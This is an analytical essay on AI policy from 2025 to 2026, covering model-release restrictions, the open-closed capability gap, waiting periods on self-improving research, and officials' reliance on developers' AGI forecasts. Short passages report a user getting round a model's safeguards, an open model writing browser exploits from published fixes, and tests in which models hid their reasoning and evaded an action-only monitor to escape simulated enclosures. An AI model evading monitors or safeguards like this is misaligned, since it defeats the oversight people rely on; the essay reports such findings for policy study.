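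Clear rules can also speed up adoption. The ESIGN Act of 2000 made electronic signatures legally valid in the United States, which helped people trust online transactions. The number of registered drones and certified pilots rose quickly after the Federal Aviation Administration issued rules for small drones in 2016. Badly drafted rules slow adoption down. A law that labels all of insurance "high-risk" treats a program that reads scanned forms the same as one that rejects claims. A law that recognises only "automated" and "human" decisions gives firms no reason to try a system in which people monitor the machine and step in when something looks wrong.

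Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to use AI themselves, at a moderate speed. New York City moved too fast when it released a chatbot without adequate tests, and businesses got advice to break the law. Waiting is also risky, because people who can't understand the tax or welfare rules already ask commercial chatbots, which aren't accountable to the government.

They also want governments to strengthen the social safety net and consider taxing AI companies to fund the arts and journalism. In 2026 they wrote that resilience, unlike restrictions on releases, imposes no costs on AI companies. But a special tax and compulsory incident reports would impose costs. These measures are less intrusive than a ban, but AI companies would still have reasons to lobby against them.

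### The exchange with Derek Thompson

In their May 2026 reply to Derek Thompson, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan explain why he shares their forecast for jobs but not their view of the dangers. AI models develop abilities that even their developers didn't expect, so Thompson thinks the government needs extraordinary rules to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. He left those rules vague, and Kapoor and Narayanan responded by defining what would make a rule extraordinary.

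These measures are precautionary, restrict people who wouldn't do the harm themselves, and bypass the usual legislative process. A law that punishes hackers has none of these features, but an emergency decree that bans a company from releasing a model because someone else might one day use it to hack has all three.

Two American episodes from the 1990s explain Kapoor and Narayanan's wariness. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to put any information about bomb-making on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor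 and Narayanan also give a counterexample, in which terrorists' use of dynamite led to a lasting expansion of FBI surveillance that the public accepted.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers don't have to wait for diffusion, so the case against restrictions depends on whether defenders can keep up. In computer security, automated tools that anyone can download have for years been better than any unaided person at finding flaws. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did because they could run them on their own systems with deeper access. Defenders did less well in the early years of the internet, when teenagers brought down large shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan think it plausible that government action to improve security could have reduced the damage.

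They also admit that the United States is bad at the kind of governing that resilience requires. It would need Congress to pass laws and provide money, agencies to cooperate, and somebody to get warnings to thousands of local organisations. Decades of added veto points and procedures have made all this slow. By contrast, a president can restrict a company with one signature, for instance under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry. They had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency, audits and safe harbours, which people on both sides support.

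This admission weakens some of the proposals much more than others. Screening DNA orders requires a government to supervise the firms that make DNA, while protecting schools and hospitals requires it to reach thousands of separate institutions, many with no security staff. A state with little capacity could screen DNA orders well but fail to protect schools and hospitals for years, and delaying the spread of dangerous models would be useful during that time.

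### How many months does restriction buy?

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nonproliferation can't gain more than a few months, because anyone can soon download a model about as good as the best closed ones. Several groups have since measured the gap between open and closed models in different ways. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days earlier a closed model on public sale had first matched an open model's score on a general index of ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and AISI give separate estimates for hacking. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't have seen. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives an overall judgement of the gap's history.

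| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best Chinese open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open-weight model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |
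| Interconnects | Overall judgement | 6–18 months |

So Kapoor and Narayanan are right that the gap is a matter of months, but "a few" is too low for hacking, the danger that most worried governments in 2026. There is no steady trend either. AISI's gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured for most of 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate for general ability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. AISI also warns that its result is not a prediction of how soon open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

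The gap also doesn't measure how much time a restriction would add, because all these figures describe a world in which open-weight releases are legal. An American ban might add no time, since the leading open-weight models are Chinese and would stay online, while an effective worldwide ban could add years. Chip controls may already have lengthened the gap. Since companies finish models before they sell them, the most advanced private systems may also be further ahead than these comparisons show.

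The value of a few months' delay depends on how defenders use it. For example, a hospital group might need nine months to repair the flaws that a new closed model can find. If criminals can download an equally good model after three months, the hospitals are exposed for six. A restriction that delays that download by three months would halve the exposure, and so would a grant that cuts the repair time to six months. Together they would eliminate it. Restriction and resilience measures can therefore complement each other, provided that the hospitals can use the closed model while the criminals can't.

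Published fixes can also help attackers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by reading fixes that the browser's makers had published but not yet sent to users. Months of warning are of little use to an organisation that installs updates once a year, so a government that gains time also has to pay for faster updates.

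The verdict on chip controls changes when they are judged by how much time they give defenders. In May 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan called a lead of months "of little consequence" because they were comparing it with the decades an economy needs to absorb AI. In May 2026 they called the controls a modest intervention, since countries often restrict exports of sensitive goods, but said they do little to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. The two statements are compatible, because the first is about how much the controls achieve and the second is mainly about how restrictive they are. But a hospital security team plans in months, so if the controls do delay foreign models by even three months, the delay matters more to that team than to a trade ministry.

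### The order of June 2026

The US government soon imposed a much harsher restriction. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. Americans could in theory keep using the models, but the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) pointed out that the order was in practice a blanket ban. Anthropic had no quick way to separate Americans from foreigners among its hundreds of millions of users, so it cut everybody off.

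Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had got round Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration, which turned up a few minor, already known flaws, and said other models on sale could find them too. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and officials may have had evidence they didn't share. Still, outsiders can't judge whether the government's reasons were good enough if it withholds them.

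By Kapoor and Narayanan's three criteria, the order was about as extraordinary as a measure can be. On the public evidence, the government acted before anyone had shown serious harm. It restricted millions of people who had done nothing wrong, and it used an existing export power instead of a new law. The order also stopped defenders from preparing. For example, a bank that had been using Fable 5 to find holes in its software lost access the same evening as any foreign spies using it.

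The government retreated within three weeks. On 26 June it let some American companies use Mythos 5 again (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*), and on 30 June it lifted the remaining controls. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the right to reimpose the controls. Reporting malicious activity is close to the incident reporting that Narayanan and Kapoor support, and Congress could have required it without shutting anything down.

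The order had little lasting effect as a nonproliferation measure. Raschka's dates imply that Fable 5 went on sale around 9 June. On 4 November, less than five months after the order, the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher than Fable 5 on the same general index. The foreigners the order had shut out could then download a better general-purpose model and keep it. The comparison is less reliable for hacking, where open-weight models were further behind, and it doesn't cover Mythos 5.

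The order also caused problems abroad. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed AI of its own. A country that fears losing access has good reason to build or download a model that nobody can switch off, which nonproliferation is meant to prevent. Moonshot announced an earlier model, Kimi K3, on 17 July. Within three days it had to stop taking new subscribers because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026). That demand might be due to the model's quality alone and not to the American order.

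Restrictions continued, but less visibly. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an order inviting developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. Kapoor and Narayanan had ranked a rumoured version of this plan low on their scale, because voluntary tests can give defenders a head start. But the plan reportedly left out open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw if a test finds a problem after release. By August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) was saying that the administration regularly prevented releases "based on unspecified criteria".

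Critics drew different lessons. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that controls on access concentrate power in a few companies and agencies, and may divert money and attention from repairing weak computer systems. The legal think tank LawAI objects that officials were using powers designed for other purposes, with no due process for the company. It wants Congress to replace those powers with a proper law. Anthropic, which has a similar position, had asked Congress two days before the order to let the government block dangerous releases. In its protest, it repeated that the government should have this power, under a transparent legal process.

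In July, House members of both parties introduced a bill of this kind, the FRONTIER Act. As the Foundation for American Innovation explains, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside body to inspect their records and judge their safety measures every six months. The inspectors would send their findings to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time. A broader group of developers would have to publish a safety plan and follow it.

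Publishing safety plans fits the transparency that Narayanan and Kapoor would keep. The inspectors are fairly close to their idea of several competing regulators, and show a weakness in it. Each developer would choose its own inspector, and an inspector who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and many of the ratings were far too generous. The Commerce Department could reduce this risk by assigning inspectors itself or by withdrawing the licences of careless ones.

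Compulsory testing also requires test methods, danger thresholds and assessors, most of which still have to be put in place. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that a separate proposal by OpenAI specified in detail how federal law would override state laws but covered these requirements much less fully. Testing therefore depends on the same scarce public expertise as resilience does, and a government that wants either should start by hiring experts.

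### Slowing the loop

In autumn 2026 the debate moved from who may use a model to what a laboratory may do with it. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a law, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one.

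In a September Substack note, posted under the name aisnakeoil, Narayanan responded to an Anthropic chart of how much of the company's research AI was doing. The note argues that handing tasks to AI is far from automating a whole process, and further still from an intelligence explosion. Software companies still needed people even when AI wrote nearly all their code. Narayanan expects the same in research, with people doing the work that nobody can specify well enough to hand to AI.

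Narayanan considers this human bottleneck a good thing because it keeps people in control. They don't need to approve every step, but they do need enough chances to review the work and change its direction. Fully recursive self-improvement could remove those chances, so Narayanan calls such a closed loop "a much more important and tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds". A regulator can judge a model's size from the computation used, but not whether anybody still understands how the laboratory made it.

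A waiting period has an attractive property for people who disagree about self-improvement. During the wait, the laboratory can go on working with its older model. If the new model would make research *s* times faster, a wait of *w* days delays the next model by

*w*(1 − 1/*s*) days,

provided that the laboratory doesn't finish the next model before the wait is over. Take a wait of 75 days. If the new model would speed research up by only 10%, the delay is about 7 days. If it would double the speed, the delay is about 38 days, and if it would make research ten times faster, about 68. So if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the bottlenecks, the rule costs very little, and if they are wrong, it slows the process down when that matters most. By their own test, which favours policies that do no harm when the assumptions behind them fail, it does well.

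It also does fairly well on the three marks. It is precautionary, but Congress would have to pass it, and it would restrict only the laboratory whose research creates the risk. The public could keep using existing models, and nobody would have to ban open weights.

A delay and a closed-loop rule still protect against different risks. A company could wait 75 days, then let the new model design, train and approve its successor with no person involved. Another could use each new model from the first day but keep researchers in charge of every important decision. Narayanan is concerned about the first company, which the waiting period would slow but not stop. Testing the new model during the wait could reveal dangers before the loop began, but a regulator would also need a rule about who decides what happens afterwards.

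That rule would be hard to write. A laboratory could satisfy a requirement for human involvement by paying someone just to click "approve", and Narayanan and Kapoor expect routine approvals to become meaningless. A better rule might require named researchers to choose the experiments, explain the results in their own words and have the power to stop a training run. Inspectors inside the laboratory could check this by questioning the researchers. The rule would also need to define "much stronger", or companies will release a series of slightly stronger models and never have to wait.

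The rule also raises the question of whose interests it serves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed in September that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself and noted that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race it wanted to slow. A waiting period set by law addresses part of this objection, since it would bind Anthropic too. Anthropic has begun its own trial, waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. Under the formula above, this wait delays the next model by a week if the new model doubles the speed of research.

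Foreign competitors wouldn't have to wait. Raschka found that the best Chinese open-weight model trailed by 93 days. If each 75-day wait sets an American laboratory back 38 days, two waits would use up most of that lead. That loss would be serious for someone who believes that the first country to reach superintelligence wins everything. Narayanan and Kapoor don't believe this, so on their view a government could accept the delay.

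## How far did officials take developers' timelines on trust?

Every measure in that debate, from a short waiting period to a crash programme, requires someone in government to estimate how soon AI will become far more capable. Much of what officials hear about this comes from companies that sell AI. Critics such as the AI Now Institute suspect that governments have mostly repeated what those companies told them.

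Each official statement can fairly be judged by whether the speaker defined AGI, cited any source other than developers, allowed for the developers' commercial interest, and addressed opposing views. It also matters whether spending or legislation followed. A minister who repeats a chief executive's forecast in a speech but spends nothing has made a much smaller mistake than one who closes a training college because of it.

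Officials can reasonably listen to developers, who know how their unreleased models perform and whose forecasts can still be correct even though they have a stake in the outcome. But officials are at fault if they listen to nobody else or present a company's forecast as the government's own.

### Von der Leyen's "next year"

The European case is the best documented, because someone requested the relevant documents. On 20 May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that during negotiations over the current EU budget "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025). She said the Commission now expected this "already next year".

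She was arguing for a more flexible budget. The EU fixes 90% of its spending at the start of a seven-year cycle, and the tools for moving money around were worth less than 4% of the total. She cited AI as a change that nobody had foreseen in 2019 and 2020, then went on to storms and floods. She did not ask for money to build AGI or prepare for it. She also didn't explain what "human reasoning" meant or how anyone would know that AI had approached it.

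The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the evidence behind the forecast and waited about three months for an answer. L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* gives the fullest account of the reply. The Commission cited the scientific literature and its own staff's professional knowledge. It also named Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, and Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor who has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

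On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the statement. It had 73 signatories, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), and more than 200 within days. They worked in fields from computer science and cognitive science to sociology. A Czech blog post, *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), reproduces the letter's opening. The signatories wrote that von der Leyen had relied on Amodei, Huang and Altman, and dismissed the three executives' claims as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". They wanted the Commission to examine such claims properly and seek impartial scientific evidence. Combs, in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, quotes their warning that relying on executives "undermines the ability" of the Commission to judge the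 companies it regulates.

The signatories have a good case, but if L'Indipendente's account is right, their passage about von der Leyen's sources left out the two least helpful to that case, Bengio and the Commission's staff. Bengio doesn't sell chips or subscriptions and is well known for warning about AI's dangers. Still, one eminent professor is no substitute for a survey of the field, and the Commission could have used the one that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had published two months before the speech. The surveyed researchers' doubts about scaling don't refute a forecast of "human reasoning" by 2026, but they show serious disagreement, which von der Leyen didn't mention.

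The reference to the literature is hard to assess because L'Indipendente names no study that gives 2026 as the date. It is also unclear whether the speechwriters had these sources in May or officials collected them later to answer the request. RTÉ reported that the ICCL noticed at least one link in the reply came from ChatGPT and complained to the European Ombudsman. Such a link shows only that someone used a chatbot to find a page, but an institution under criticism for trusting AI companies would have been wiser to find its sources another way.

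In RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a spokesperson said the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, only observing that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. The spokesperson added that planners should prepare for several scenarios. The denial is hard to reconcile with the words "we expect". Something can approach human reasoning without reaching it, but few people in the audience would have noticed that distinction. The point about scenarios is fair, and it matches the President's argument about the budget.

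It is harder to tell whether officials spent money because of these timelines. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, argue that speculation about AGI has entered EU policy. They quote the Commission's AI Continent plan, which expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They also list harmful consequences of enthusiasm for AI, including €7 million over three years for GPT@EC, the Commission's own generative AI project, and a goal of tripling Europe's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024.

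Most of these costs don't depend on AGI. The Commission's project costs about €2.3 million a year, and a government that expected decades of gradual change might well pay for it. Data centres run ordinary AI too. A better example of spending that might depend on AGI is the plan for "gigafactories", huge computing centres for training advanced models, for which the Commission hoped to raise €20 billion. A government that expected slow diffusion might have put more of that into training and digital records. But the plan came out in April 2025, before the speech, and the Commission has a separate strategy, Apply AI, for getting organisations to use the technology. Shrishak and Birhane dislike that strategy as well, because in it the Commission asks organisations to consider AI whenever they make strategic decisions. They object to official enthusiasm for AI in general, so they only partly agree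 with Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to help with adoption.

### Right for the wrong reasons?

Von der Leyen's forecast has proved more accurate than the letter against it. By the end of 2026 AI had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which on any ordinary reading approaches human reasoning. In mathematics it goes well beyond what nearly all people can do. According to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*, the signatories held that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. That claim was too strong even in 2025, when scores on reasoning tests were rising fast, although nobody could have used them to predict a reliable date.

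Someone who took her to mean that AI would soon do a professional's whole job would judge the forecast differently. None of the models Epoch AI tried on its own office work in late 2026 met the standard it expects of an employee. She never defined the term, so both readings are possible and the forecast could hardly have been wrong.

Even a precise forecast that came true would not excuse the sourcing. Suppose an official starts by giving a 20% chance to some advance arriving next year. A company that sells AI says it will arrive. If the company would say so 90% of the time when the advance really is coming, and 80% of the time when it isn't, its statement should raise the official's estimate only to

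0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 22%.

Now suppose that an independent tester makes the same prediction, and would do so 80% of the time if the advance were coming and 20% of the time if it weren't. The official's estimate rises to 50%. If the advance then arrives, both the company and the tester were right, but only the tester had given the official much reason to expect it. An official who had trusted the company as much as the tester would be just as confident in the company's next prediction, which might be wrong.

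The executives deserve some credit for a correct call, and officials should listen to them a little more closely as a result. How much more closely depends on how often they have been wrong, which nobody seems to have counted for the Commission. Farrell and Shalizi report that a person close to DOGE used the same date to justify something worse, the firing of government experts. If von der Leyen had been wrong, Europe would have had a somewhat more flexible budget, but an agency that fires its experts on the same forecast can't easily get them back.

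### A race with one known runner

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress on relations between the two countries. In November 2024 it published 32 recommendations, and the first, as MeriTalk reported, was that Congress should fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* points out that these are different standards. A system that only equals people would meet the first but not the second.

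Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but the commission's report gave little evidence for this. The report runs to 793 pages with 344 endnotes, yet Obsolete found only a handful of references to AGI. All were in the passages recommending that America race to build it, and none showed that China was doing so. The report also contained elementary errors, including several references to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and a description of OpenAI, a company, as a "closed model".

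China's published plans were more ordinary. In 2017 its State Council set a target to lead the world in AI by 2030, with an industry worth 1 trillion yuan. Obsolete converts this to about $190 billion in 2024 dollars and compares it with a commercial projection of $155 billion for the Chinese market in 2030. A target 23% above a market forecast is ambitious industrial policy, but far from a plan for a machine that would transform the economy. Published plans can't rule out a secret programme, and Obsolete doesn't claim that China is not racing. But the burden of proof was on the commission, because it wanted a wartime effort in response.

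Axios (2025) asked two commissioners for their reasons the following February. Michael Kuiken had told colleagues to assume that China's progress might surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was ahead. This is an argument for acting without evidence. It has some force, because spies do miss things, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had just startled Washington with a very capable model. But DeepSeek's success showed what Chinese engineers could do, not what the Chinese government was trying to do. Kuiken's assumption would also justify racing any rival, because no intelligence report could overturn it.

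Obsolete describes the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union turned out to have four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens. By then, the claim had helped elect a president and justify a large military build-up.

Axios also asked about the danger of people losing control of AGI. Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one, and that the risks would need to be discussed along the way. He did not address whether anyone could control it. Tong, who wrote the Reuters story, noted that Helberg was a senior adviser to Palantir, which sells AI software to governments. Kuiken expected the project to work through contracts with AI companies. The money would have gone to the companies whose forecasts made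 AGI seem close, though neither this nor Helberg's role proves that anyone recommended the project for profit.

The commission can only advise, and it gave no specific investment strategy. Congress legislated on AGI a year later by creating a committee.

### What the White House said about AGI in 2025

Ben Buchanan's interview with Ezra Klein appeared in March 2025, six weeks after he left the Biden White House. The New York Times headline, *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, was stronger than what Buchanan said. He disliked the term "AGI" and wasn't sure that AI would be able to do almost any cognitive task within four years, but he expected something close to that. Salvaggio's complaint that the meaning of AGI drifted during the conversation is fair, and "something close" makes the forecast even harder to check.

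Buchanan had better grounds than the commissioners. He relied largely on the trend in successive models' capabilities, and the government had started to collect its own evidence. Under an executive order of October 2023, developers of the largest models had to share the results of their safety tests with the government. A new federal institute also tested some models before their release. Such tests can show whether a model would help someone hack a computer or make a dangerous chemical, but not when it will replace workers such as accountants. Buchanan therefore had to use his own judgement to get from the evidence to a date.

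He also described a weakness in the government's position. The Pentagon had paid for much of the early work on strategic technologies such as nuclear power and the internet, and so had first-hand knowledge of them. It had not paid for modern AI, so officials needed the companies to tell them what was coming. This dependence is a reason for more public testing and for distrusting any official timeline that isn't based on such testing.

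The Biden administration introduced its most forceful measure in this field, export controls on advanced chips, in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out. The many company forecasts that followed ChatGPT therefore can't explain the original controls, though they may have made the later, stricter versions easier to justify.

Donald Trump's advisers soon took the opposite view. In August 2025, after GPT-5 had disappointed many users, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was now effectively disproved. David Sacks, who led the administration's AI policy, argued that predictions of a rapid take-off had been wrong. He said the leading companies' models were clustering around similar scores, and none had improved itself and left the others behind.

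Neither Krishnan nor Sacks had simply accepted the developers' timelines, but by the standards applied to von der Leyen they did little better. A disappointing product can't disprove a forecast about the next several years, and the models of 2026 were far more capable than GPT-5. Both men had worked in venture capital, and their administration wanted light regulation and large sales of American AI abroad, which are easier to defend if nothing alarming is about to happen. Sacks's observation about clustering has held up better, since several companies were still close together at the end of 2026. That is evidence against one company pulling far ahead, but it is little help in predicting how soon all of them might reach AGI.

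### The Pentagon's AGI committee

Section 1535 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). It required the defence secretary to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff were to chair it, with the deputy heads of the armed services among the other members. Lawfare notes that the act lists AGI among the things the committee must prepare for but does not define the term.

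The steering committee's tasks, as described in DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025), are mostly ones the US-China Commission had skipped. The committee must forecast the technology's path, including agents, unusual chip designs and several other possible routes to AGI. It must study what America's adversaries are doing, "including any pursuit or development" of AGI, which leaves open whether they are pursuing it. It must also examine whether commanders could still oversee and override AI systems, and draw up a policy for adopting them safely.

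Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June 2026, six months later, that the committee existed or had met. The Pentagon doesn't have to announce the committee's creation or its meetings, so the lack of public evidence doesn't prove neglect. In March, Senator Jim Banks had asked for a staff briefing on the Pentagon's plans within 60 days.

The law makes the committee easy to neglect. It gives the committee no staff or budget of its own and requires only one meeting every three months. The report is due on 31 January 2027, so the members might meet only three or four times before they finish it. Basumallik and colleagues worry that such senior people will hand the work to subordinates, who will write something that satisfies Congress and leave the difficult questions for later. They see more promise in the eleven months between the report and the committee's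 expiry at the end of 2027, if Congress keeps asking what the committee is doing.

A committee of this sort prepares for the possibility of imminent AGI without making it the working assumption of American defence policy. Other deadlines in the same act suggest that Congress wasn't assuming it either. A separate team has until June 2027 to write a standard method for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, and the assessments of its major systems aren't due until January 2028. Congress would probably have set earlier deadlines if it had expected AGI by 2027.

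The Pentagon got firmer orders on adopting existing AI than on AGI, for which it had a committee with no money. Horowitz and Kahn had feared the opposite, that a fixation on AGI would crowd out adoption. Many of the act's nearly two dozen provisions on AI aim to speed up adoption. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a strategy memo that made speed the priority, and in June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 120 days to change its buying rules so that staff would get the newest models quickly.

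Some in Congress wanted to do more. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) received an amendment proposing an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the Pentagon's chief AI officer to study what AGI would mean for national security. This would also be preparation, but one office would be responsible for it, whereas the existing committee has no such office and its members are very busy.

### China's adoption targets

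In its August 2025 AI Plus plan, China's State Council set targets for AI agents and devices with built-in AI to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. Officials in every province can act on these targets, which don't depend on a forecast of AGI. The targets are less exact than they look, because a factory that runs one chatbot and a factory that has reorganised around AI might both count as users. For a local official under pressure to reach 70%, the chatbot would be much cheaper.

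Among the large powers' policies, the plan is the closest to Narayanan and Kapoor's advice, apart from their concern for liberty. It also makes Helberg's claim about a race look weaker in hindsight. But a state can publicly pursue adoption while its companies pursue AGI, and several Chinese companies openly say they are doing so. The targets are good evidence of the government's priorities for spending and administration, but poor evidence of what it believes about the next five years.

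### "Super intelligence" by order

Trump's position changed several times in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 29 September he signed an order that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred name for AI. The order followed a White House summit with technology executives, who signed an accord of their own, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). By early November Trump was telling reporters that he didn't mind guardrails, but on 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed any robust regulation.

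The order applies the term "super intelligence" to technology that already exists, so it can't count as a forecast. Under the new usage, the term covers even a program that sorts a tax office's post, and officials need another term for AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. That period ended on 28 November. A week later, Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still wrote "AI" and that the meaning of the new term was still causing confusion. Trump had just said that the technology might sometimes be "too super" while again praising the name.

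Officials adopted the term "super intelligence" but changed little in practice. The Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the Super Intelligence Office but said its mission, programmes and tenders would stay the same, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, summarises experts quoted by the military press as finding the term "more aspirational than accurate". In October Trump named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, but it has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. The administration's one drastic act of the year, the June order that made Anthropic shut off two models, came from worry about a particular way round the models' safeguards, not from a predicted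 date for AGI.

Some officials below the president had thought about the danger for themselves. In September, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* that dozens of serving and former American officials surveyed put the risk of losing control of AI at 10% or higher. Nearly half of the respondents worked or had worked for the Defense Department. People who worry about AI are probably more willing to answer such a survey, so it can't show how common the view is in government. A 10% chance of losing control also doesn't imply that AGI is close. But the survey does suggest that a president's speeches are a poor guide to what his officials believe.

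### Britain's own tests

Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary until September 2025, suggested that year that AGI could be close by the end of the current Parliament, which can last until 2029. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, went further and said that machines were already more intelligent than people. Shrishak and Birhane object that Wildberger gave no evidence and endorsed Nvidia's Huang in the same speech.

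Britain differs from the other cases because it had a public body that could check developers' claims. The AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million, well before Kyle's remarks. Its staff test advanced models themselves, and have compared how well open and closed models perform at hacking. Ministers can ask the institute whether a company's claims about its latest model are true.

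On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that a tipping point could be near at which AI improves itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office published the speech as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. This process is more specific than AGI, and Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to watch it. Developers warn about it too. Giella reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had recently written that it was hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". The prime minister and the industry were saying much the same thing, but it isn't clear from the speech alone who had persuaded whom.

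The institute's work supports the warning in part. In December 2026 it reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. When testers told recent models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, the models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. These are direct measurements that bear on whether people could supervise AI that was building its successor, but they don't show when such a process will begin. To estimate that, a government would need to know how much of a laboratory's research AI already does without help, and most of that information belongs to the companies.

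Policy moved more slowly than officials' language. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an agreement on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of incidents. A British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had asked for in September, is to wait until there are international principles. That sequence is slow if the tipping point is near, though the measures would be useful even if it is decades away.

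### How much was trust?

| Official or body | Main grounds | What followed | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China Commission, 2024 | An assumption about China | No crash programme in the fiscal 2026 defence act | Uncritical |
| Von der Leyen, 2025 | Three chief executives and, by one report, Bengio and her staff | A case for a flexible budget | Mostly uncritical, at low cost |
| Buchanan, 2025 | The trend in models, with some government testing | Nothing directly, as he had left office | His own judgement |
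| Krishnan and Sacks, 2025 | One weak release and similar scores among rivals | Support for the existing light touch | Too confident the other way |
| AGI steering committee, 2025 | Left for the committee to establish | A law without staff or budget | Contingency planning |
| Trump's renaming order, 2026 | None | New names and a task force | Rhetoric |
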